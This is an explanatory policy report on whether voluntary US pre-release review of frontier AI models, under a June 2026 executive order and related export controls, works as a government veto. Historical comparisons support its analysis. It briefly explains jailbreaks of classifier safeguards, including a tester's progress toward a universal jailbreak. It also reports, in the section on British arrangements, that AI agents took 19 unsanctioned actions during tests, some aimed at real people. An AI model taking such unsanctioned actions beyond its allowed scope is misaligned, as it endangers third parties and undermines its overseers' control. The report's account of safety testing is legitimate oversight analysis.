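# Does voluntary government review of AI models before release amount to a veto?

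## What is the dispute about?

In voluntary pre-release review, an AI developer lets a government body examine a new model before the public can use it. Leading US developers have taken part since 2024. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order (the June order) calling for such a review for the most capable models. No federal law requires developers to take part. The dispute is over whether a developer can, in practice, release a model when the government wants it to wait.

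The dispute became public on 7 July 2026, when the news site Axios reported in *Scoop* that the Trump administration had given OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a "green light" for the broad launch of GPT-5.6. Until then, only a short list of customers could use the model. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying in a statement, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. Axios named neither its source nor the official, so the exchange alone does little to settle the dispute.

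Critics hold that the United States now licenses AI models in all but name. Timothy B. Lee (2026) made this argument early, on 29 June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Commerce Department had just used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, against two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Anthropic had taken both offline. Lee asked whether the government had singled Anthropic out or had begun a policy for the whole industry, and he concluded from the news about GPT-5.6 that the policy was industry-wide. Adam Conner argues at greater length that the US now has a licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but he argues that the steps together amount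 to one because the president now sets the standards for a model and decides who gets it early and when the public gets it. On this view, the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to developers in every later release.

The White House says that nobody needs a licence to release an AI model, and the wording of its June order supports this. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains a clause against reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service reads the order the same way in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Trump has also not used the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to impose disclosure duties on AI companies, as Axios noted in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).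 In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the GPT-5.6 talks "a very productive process", though he has reasons to be polite because he will need to negotiate the next release.

Much of this can be true at once, since a company may not legally need permission and still decide not to launch without informal approval from Washington. But neither account fits all the facts. The export controls on Anthropic were a binding legal order, so that episode was not voluntary. Conner's reading of OpenAI's motives is an inference, and a source's account to Axios complicates it. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites the source as saying that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

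Reading the rules would help settle the question, but the White House has not released them. The Next Web reported an official's statement that the voluntary framework called for in the June order (the August framework) was complete by its deadline of 1 August, and that the benchmarks and thresholds behind it are classified. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

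The critics have different concerns. David Sacks, a chief architect of Trump's AI policy until he stepped back earlier in the year, warned that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy at its peril, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Conner worries more about unchecked presidential power. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with courts and disclosure rules limiting that power.

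### Models, releases and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of its day. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

How much say a government can have over a model depends a good deal on how people get access to it. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access through apps and programming interfaces, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. A developer can switch off a closed model at short notice, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have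 copied. According to sources cited in another Axios *Scoop* (2026), the August framework covers only closed models and disclaims any restriction on open models once they are released.

Developers often release closed models in stages. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before its general release, usually because they defend important computer systems or can help with testing. In a limited preview, the developer opens the model to a short list of customers. In a general release, anyone who signs up can use it, sometimes for a fee.

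Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers train the model to refuse some of these requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks harmful. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards, typically by wording a request unusually. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that is probably harmless and that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

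In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argues that it is probably impossible to make any model proof against all jailbreaks. If that is right, a government that withdrew models over any jailbreak, however minor, would leave none on the market. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, since it had just lost its own models, but OpenAI also grants in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker. This leaves the question of how serious a jailbreak must be before the state steps in, and the industry has no agreed scale for answering it.

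### Mythos, Fable and the turn in policy

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is the version for general use. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. For Mythos, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards and at launch gave access only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A jailbreak of Fable could alarm officials because a serious enough one would give any customer the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners.

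Those abilities had become public two months earlier, on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a predecessor called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine.

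The same skill that helps defenders find and repair flaws can help attackers find them first and break in. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers.

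Until then Trump's policy had been to keep government from interfering with AI development. On his first day in office he rescinded Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with potential military uses. Mythos led the White House to reconsider. By early May 2026 it was weighing a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, although some officials wanted early access without any power to block. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos by then, so officials could hardly treat the matter as one company's problem. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor, since the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. That history is one reason critics such as Conner do not assume the government is acting in good faith.

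Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the new programme should be. The White House abruptly postponed one draft in late May, after inviting the heads of AI companies to the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

### Who does what in government

The Commerce Department imposes export controls, which bind companies by law, and also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that developers hand over by agreement. CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,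 some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model itself can do.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency for electronic eavesdropping and code-breaking. Under the June order, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities bring them within the review. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. It and the White House science office made the request to limit GPT-5.6.

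The Treasury has also become involved, partly because of what a model like Mythos could do to banks. When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it took them to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *AI+ Government* (Axios, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow. A developer's good relationship with one office may not protect it from another. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch, and the Commerce Department issued its order three days after the launch. Before GPT-5.6 was released, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. That report relies on a single unnamed source, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that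 nobody grants approval.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement with their developers, including American ones. It briefly tested Fable 5 before launch and made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch announcement and released the model anyway, so an unwelcome test result does not by itself stop a release.

### The four instruments

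The US government has influenced releases in four ways:

- Testing agreements: a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, and often afterwards.
- Trusted-partner arrangements: a developer works with the government to choose the organisations that get a model early.
- Export controls: the Commerce Department restricts by law who may receive a technology, as it did in its letter of 12 June on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the June directive).
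- Customer approvals: the government asks a developer to confine a limited preview to customers that officials have accepted.

Export controls are the only measures that are legally binding. The others depend on a developer's consent, and the dispute is about how freely developers give it.

### Timeline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its posts, and Axios published *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) the same day. Accounts of these months often misdate the launch. Companies and the government have continued to deal with each other since the August framework. Anthropic released successors to both models in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In December, six companies that had signed an AI accord with the administration agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety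 by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | NIST |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to partners | Anthropic |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
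| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the June order | White House |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department issues the June directive; Anthropic takes both models offline | Anthropic |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | OpenAI |
| 30 June 2026 | The government lifts the export controls; Anthropic restores access the next day | Anthropic |
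| 9 July 2026 | Date OpenAI set for the public launch of GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 1 August 2026 | Deadline by which the White House says it completed the August framework | The Next Web |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners | Axios |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials meet the accord's signatories to set dates for audits and internal controls | CNA |

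## When does influence over a release amount to a veto?

The political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. This widely used definition comes from *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), which compares countries by their capacity to change policy. The US president is a veto player because a bill normally needs the president's signature, although Congress can override a refusal with a two-thirds vote in each house.

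A government holds a veto over a release if the model cannot be released without its agreement, so a government that approved every model could still hold one. Before launch, it can keep the model from the public by withholding agreement, but after launch it has to act to remove the model. The June directive took away models that customers already had, so strictly speaking it was a recall. But a developer that expects a recall three days after launch has good reason to seek the government's agreement before releasing a model, so the power to recall one model can work as a veto on the next.

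A veto does not have to come from law. *Veto Players*, a textbook chapter that draws on Tsebelis's theory, gives the example of a party that joins a governing coalition and can then typically block policy changes. A government has a formal veto over an AI model if it has the legal power to forbid the model's release, or if a rule makes the release unlawful without the government's consent. It has a de facto veto if it lacks such a power but can still stop the release because the developer will not proceed against its wishes. When a White House official said in July that no permission was required, the official denied that there was a formal veto but left open whether there was a de facto one.

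### Five degrees of influence

Most influence over a release falls short of a veto of either kind. A government may have any of the following:

- Sight of the model: officials can use it before the public does and learn what it can do, but every decision stays with the developer.
- Advice: officials tell the developer what they found and what they would change, and the developer may ignore them.
- Delaying power: the government can postpone a release for a time but cannot prevent it for good.
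- Scope control: the government influences who may use the model, in which places and under what safeguards, but the model still comes out.
- A veto: the government can prevent the release altogether, by law or in practice.

A delay with no end amounts to a veto, and so does a limited preview that never widens, at least for everyone outside it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) raises this possibility about the June order. The order asks developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, but it sets no deadline for wider release. A developer and the government could therefore keep a model among trusted partners for as long as both wanted. But both would have to want this, whereas a government with a veto can hold a model back on its own.

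Even a short delay can hurt an AI developer. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 less than three months after launching it, so a three-month hold on Fable 5 would have lasted longer than the model's time as the company's newest general release.

### Four questions to ask of any episode

1. Would the developer have released the model otherwise? If not, the government stopped nothing. An official objection to a general release of Mythos Preview, for instance, would have changed nothing, because Anthropic planned none. The most useful evidence is a launch plan that the developer made before it heard from the government.
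2. Did the developer need the government's assent, or did it only choose to wait? The clearest evidence comes from developers that go ahead regardless. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 despite AISI's findings is one example.
3. What sanction stood behind the request? It might be prosecution, a lost contract or nothing worse than an official's displeasure. For a de facto veto, the sanction has to be bad enough that the developer would sooner shelve the model than suffer it. Anything milder only puts a price on the release.
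4. Could the government have held out indefinitely? A deadline, a court ruling or a change of policy may end the hold. If the developer can count on one of these arriving, the government has only delaying power.

An episode shows a de facto veto only if the developer wanted to release the model, would not do so without the government's approval, feared a serious sanction and could not wait the government out. A formal veto is easier to establish because the law requires approval, and it exists even when the developer is in no hurry. Whether the developer wanted to release the model may be the hardest condition to verify, since companies rarely publish the launch dates they gave up.

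### Why compliance proves little

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to. This is consistent with the government having a veto, but also with OpenAI thinking the request was sensible. A developer worried about cyberattacks may want a slow rollout anyway.

A developer may also gain from taking part in the review. According to an analysis in Just Security, the leading developers have staked billions of dollars on AI and want protection from whatever might erode their position. Under the June order, they help write the review framework and choose the trusted partners, while smaller rivals have to seek admission. Taking part also gives them some of the state's legitimacy. This is an inference from the companies' interests, but some evidence supports it. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push Washington to make evaluations of advanced systems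 mandatory, which a reluctant participant would be unlikely to do. But a company might also ask for fixed rules because informal ones leave it exposed.

The absence of a visible threat does not show that a company acted freely. *Governance by Shakedown* (Pollack, 2026) describes how Trump, early in his second term, issued executive orders against five large law firms, suspending their security clearances and restricting their access to government buildings. Four of the firms sued and won. The fifth, Paul Weiss, settled within a week and pledged $40 million of free legal work. Eight more firms then made deals, although no order had named them. Viewed alone, those eight deals would have looked voluntary, since none of the firms had been sanctioned. The four firms that sued show that heavy pressure can still fall short of a veto.

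Refusals are therefore better evidence than agreements, as are comparisons between similar organisations when a government can influence only one of them.

### Arm-twisting and agency threats

Legal scholars have argued about this kind of pressure for decades. In 1997 the law professor Lars Noah called it "administrative arm-twisting", and in 2008 he described how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it, in a passage quoted on a drug-law blog (Bexis 2008). Congress originally gave the FDA only a few cumbersome enforcement tools, such as seizing products, seeking injunctions and pursuing criminal penalties. According to Noah, the agency achieves more by threatening a sanction or withholding a benefit until a company "voluntarily" does something the FDA could not have ordered.

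In Noah's account, the threatened sanction need not have anything to do with the request. A drug company that will need approval for its next product has a reason to cooperate on this one, and an AI developer may cooperate for the same reason if it wants a government contract. Pollack distinguishes such pressure from ordinary law enforcement, in which officials normally investigate before they punish, choose targets based on evidence and fit the remedy to the violation. The weaker the connection between the stated problem and what officials demand, the more the episode looks like coercion.

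Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends informal threats in industries that are changing fast. When a technology or business model is new, regulators know too little to write a good rule, and a bad one may last for years. If they do nothing, they give up oversight while the industry is taking shape. An agency can make a threat quickly and drop it when the facts change. Wu accepts that threats become much harder to justify once an industry settles. Frontier AI is close to the kind of fast-changing industry he has in mind.

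Wu counts a statement as a threat only if an official warns that the agency may act against something a company is doing or plans to do. Warning letters, speeches and private meetings can all qualify, but a study or a set of guidelines does not. By this test, an official who tells an AI developer about a problem is giving advice, unless they add that the agency is considering export controls, which would make it a threat.

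In the best-known reply, *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) argues that Wu sets up a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can hold an inquiry or a workshop, or it can start writing a rule and stop if the rule proves unnecessary. If speed matters, the law on rulemaking has an emergency procedure. Brito also asks how officials who know too little to write a rule can know that anyone needs to intervene. His objection is strong when a problem can wait for an inquiry, but weaker for a model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system. The emergency procedure would help there only if an agency already had authority over the subject, and according to Just Security's analysis, the June order invokes no statute that would grant it.

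One of Wu's examples shows how well a threat can work without legal authority. In 2004 Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. No rule backed the speech. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In 2005 the company signed a settlement and made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or conceding that the FCC had any authority in the matter. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC had no such authority over the internet service of Comcast, a much larger provider.

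Wu and Brito disagree about whether threats are good policy, but both assume that companies often give in to them. Pollack attributes this to timing, because officials can harm a company at once, while courts take months or years to undo the harm. A legally weak threat can therefore support a de facto veto until a court acts, which may be long enough in a market where models last three months.

Walters (2026) describes a field of "communicative administration" that escapes the usual constraints of administrative law. He thinks it can achieve goals that formal regulation no longer can, but could also become a tool of democratic backsliding. The Constitution still sets some limits, since Lakier (2026) reads a recent Supreme Court ruling as forbidding officials to use informal pressure to get around the First Amendment.

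### Foreign investment: a voluntary filing with a veto behind it

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Filing is mandatory for certain deals but voluntary for most. Investors still file often, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025.

| | 2016–2025 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full notices filed | 2,263 | 207 |
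| Notices that led to an investigation | 1,261 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 555 | 61 |
| Presidential decisions | 9 | 2 |

Investors file with CFIUS because they can be reviewed even if they don't. CFIUS can examine a deal that nobody reported, even after it has closed, and the law firm HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that this power never expires. A deal that CFIUS clears gets a "safe harbor", meaning the government will not reopen it unless, for example, the parties misstated something important or broke their commitments. The president can prohibit a deal or order the buyer to sell. This formal veto comes from the Defense Production Act, which Trump has not used for AI models.

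Presidents have rarely used the power, making only nine decisions. The 555 withdrawals greatly overstate how many deals investors abandoned, because investors often file again. Of the 61 notices they withdrew in 2025, they refiled 51, usually because CFIUS had told them about a security risk and they wanted more time to consider its conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS had either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed some that the parties would not accept.

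The fair comparison for 2025 is between seven deals abandoned under pressure and two prohibited by the president. The veto's informal effect was three or four times as large as its formal use, not 60 times. Even this may understate the effect, because the figures omit deals that investors never attempted.

CFIUS changed more deals than it stopped. In 2025 it cleared 15 notices after the parties accepted conditions, which can include limits on who sees sensitive technology or who may hold certain jobs. Such conditions are close to what scope control would mean for an AI model.

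The committee's deadlines show that a limit on delay can be less firm than it looks. A review takes up to 45 days and an investigation normally up to another 45, after which the president has 15 days to decide. But investors who withdraw and refile in effect agree to a longer wait, because the alternative may be a referral to the president. Gaps in government funding also paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total on cases from 2025. A prohibition need not be final either. A president prohibited one deal in 2025, but a new review later led to an agreement on conditions.

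### Cryptography papers: a review that researchers could ignore

The National Security Agency, whose director now decides which AI models the June order covers, has run a voluntary review before. In the late 1970s, academics began publishing strong encryption methods. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would notice weaknesses in the ones they already had.

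The NSA's early dealings with researchers went badly, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that papers at its coming symposium might break arms-export law. The society held the symposium anyway, and the government did nothing. The NSA's director later denied that the agency was behind the letter. Meanwhile, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them by the computer scientist George Davida, who faced two years in prison if he disclosed how his device worked. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests.

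In 1980 a study group of academics, with the NSA's general counsel among its nine members, set out to find a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and instead proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency could suggest changes or a delay, and an author who objected could appeal to a five-member committee. Authors did not have to submit their papers to the NSA or accept its advice.

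By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two, and both cases were settled to everyone's satisfaction. These settlements are weak evidence of who held the power, because compliance is hard to interpret. The NSA's own complaints are stronger evidence that it lacked a veto. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through the system and damage national security, and it disliked reviewing manuscripts that journals were already considering. An agency with a veto would have had neither worry. The NSA's review let it see the papers and offer advice.

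Davida, also a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one. The government had binding powers through secrecy orders and export law, but they were not part of the review.

Researchers on federal grants faced firmer terms. When the National Science Foundation funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in December 1980, it required him to report any results that might need classification and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. If they did not classify the work in that time, he could publish. The wait let officials delay publication, though classification would have gone further. The government's leverage came from its funding, but MIT still objected to the wording and negotiated different terms for its researcher, Ronald Rivest.

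### Bird flu papers: one request and one licence

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. Fouchier sent his manuscript to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

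In December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing either paper in full, though it had no power to stop the journals. The Red Deer Advocate's *Controversial bird flu study ready to fly* reports that the board advised the government to ask the journals to withhold details of the methods. Both authors agreed to make cuts to their papers.

The compromise then failed because some scientists would still need the full versions, and nobody found a workable way to share them selectively. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said that this left an all-or-nothing choice and was a major reason for the board's later reversal, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). On 30 March 2012, after hearing new details from the researchers, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

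Fouchier still could not publish, because the Dutch government said he needed an export licence. Many Dutch officials had wanted to block the paper outright but had no other legal tool, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). European export rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier believed the exemption covered him. In April he said he would never apply for a permit to publish a manuscript. A ministry spokeswoman replied that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). Within ten days of that report, he had applied under protest and received the licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published the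 paper in June.

The two manuscripts make an unusually good comparison because the same board objected to both and cleared both on the same day, but only Fouchier's still needed a Dutch licence, which took another four weeks. The American request to limit what the authors published held up both papers for more than three months, mainly because the authors complied. They may have been thinking of future funding, since a US government agency had paid for both studies. The Dutch rule was a formal veto, even though the government eventually granted the licence. Fouchier wanted to publish and said so, but he gave way when the ministry threatened him with prison.

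Whether the law required a licence is less clear. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in July 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for and received the licence, so there was nothing left to decide. He may have obeyed a rule that did not apply to him. The voluntary cuts may even have made his position worse. CIDRAP News cites a National Public Radio report that export controls took effect because the exemption for basic research required the researchers to share their findings in full, and they were no longer doing so.

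### What made review binding

The foreign investor and the Dutch virologist faced a government that could punish them or undo what they had done. The cryptographers who sent papers to the NSA faced no such threat from the review itself. But a review could also have force without a legal sanction.

Timing also mattered. The NSA read manuscripts while journals were considering them, so a slow review did not delay publication. Fouchier could not lawfully send his revised paper to *Science* until he had his licence, so he had to wait while the Dutch government deliberated. An AI developer that gives officials a model and keeps its launch date is in the same position as the cryptographers. If it promises not to launch until the officials have finished, its position is closer to Fouchier's, even if the promise is not legally binding.

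It also matters whether a government can reverse a release. CFIUS can leave most filings voluntary because the president can order a buyer to divest years after an acquisition. A government can similarly order a developer to withdraw a closed AI model after release. But nobody can recall a published paper or open model weights, so a government that wants to control them has to act before publication. The threat of later action therefore gives a government far more influence over a closed model than over an open one, regardless of the review framework's terms.

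Voluntary review of AI models differs from the review of foreign investment by CFIUS because it provides no safe harbor. Investors submit to CFIUS partly because clearance protects them afterwards. Anthropic's weeks of joint testing on Fable 5 gave it no such protection from the Commerce Department.

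## What do the voluntary arrangements let the government do?

The government's oldest tool is the testing agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one with the US AI Safety Institute, agreeing to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies also agreed to research how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. According to NIST, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

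The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding. NIST announced no requirement that the companies delay a launch until testing is finished or the institute is satisfied. NIST may have left terms out of its announcement, but a power to hold back a model would have been the most important term in either agreement, and the government would have had good reason to publicize it.

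In May 2026 CAISI, the institute's successor, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They built on the earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The new agreements support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST again mentions no condition on release. It hopes the work will lead to "voluntary product improvements", which means the developer decides whether to fix a problem.

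The developer learns what the testers found, and officials well beyond CAISI may too. Some agencies have binding powers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposes export controls, and NIST mentions no barrier between CAISI and the rest of the department. A bad test result cannot stop a release under these agreements as NIST describes them, but it could give the department grounds for an order that does.

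The public learns much less. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI published some reports on how safely AI systems performed but has stopped, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

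The same article describes CAISI as a weak institution. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute its findings, while others think the move could bring it more money and attention. If the account is right, test results can now reach the people who make political decisions about a release more directly, but the agreements give CAISI no more power than before.

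### The British arrangements

The UK also began by asking for access. At the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the body now called AISI, says that AISI is not a regulator and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". AISI also does not aim to declare any system safe, since evaluations may not find the limits of what a model can do or prove that its safeguards work. A developer therefore can neither pass AISI's tests nor fail them in any legal sense.

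AISI's remit is wider than the cyber abilities that concern the June order. The UK government listed four early priorities:

- Abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as skill in cyberattacks, biology or chemistry
- Effects on society, including manipulation and damage to democracy
- The strength of a system's safeguards
- Signs that people could lose control of a system

AISI shares its findings, where it considers this appropriate, with ministers and regulators, companies, other governments and the public.

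Voluntary arrangements can give the AI Security Institute (AISI) deep access. Anthropic and OpenAI have given its researchers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which calls the collaborations voluntary. Microsoft agreed in 2026 to let both AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. But a tester without legal powers depends on the developer to decide when testing happens. AISI writes in its report on trends in frontier AI that a more sophisticated approach would test models at intervals throughout their development, whenever the risk rises enough to matter.

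The limits of the arrangement became a political issue in the summer of 2026. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations outside the test, although AISI found no resulting harm. Customers already had access to both models, and AISI had no power to withdraw them. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law on it.

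### The June order, clause by clause

In section 3 of the June order, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a common procedure for this kind of review. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the work. CAISI's parent, NIST, has only a consulting role, so CAISI, which has the testing agreements, is not in charge of the new framework.

Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber abilities. Officials must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to share very little.

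The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, as a result, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and people outside government do not get the usual chance to comment on a new federal standard. However, the order itself places no duty on the developer of a covered model, who may choose whether to take the next steps. The director of the NSA can bring a model within the scope of the review when its developer did not expect it, but cannot use section 3 to make the developer submit it.

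Section 3(b) sets out those steps. The agencies are to design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" do the following:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners that will get early access.

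The conditions on the second step protect the developer. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, as well as limits on use and disclosure. The order leaves the definition of "appropriate" to the framework. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of simulated attacks on it. It also assumes that developers can decline to take part, because it warns of gaps in coverage if major ones do.

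The third step gives the government a share in a decision that Anthropic made alone when it chose the partners for Mythos Preview. The order does not specify what happens if the government and the developer disagree about a partner. Presumably the developer could leave the framework, or the government could refuse to endorse the list. On paper this is shared scope control, but it covers only the organisations that get the model first.

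### When the 30 days end

The 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service correctly reports. Many other reports say or imply that they end at public release. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a programme for sharing models before they reach the public, with government access for up to 30 days "before release". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* likewise counts the days until models are "released".

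Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 October. If it offers the full 30 days, the government gets the model on 1 September. The public might get it a week or several months after the partners do, because the order sets no length for the partner stage. Under the common misreading, the model would reach the public by 1 October, and the review would delay the developer by at most a month.

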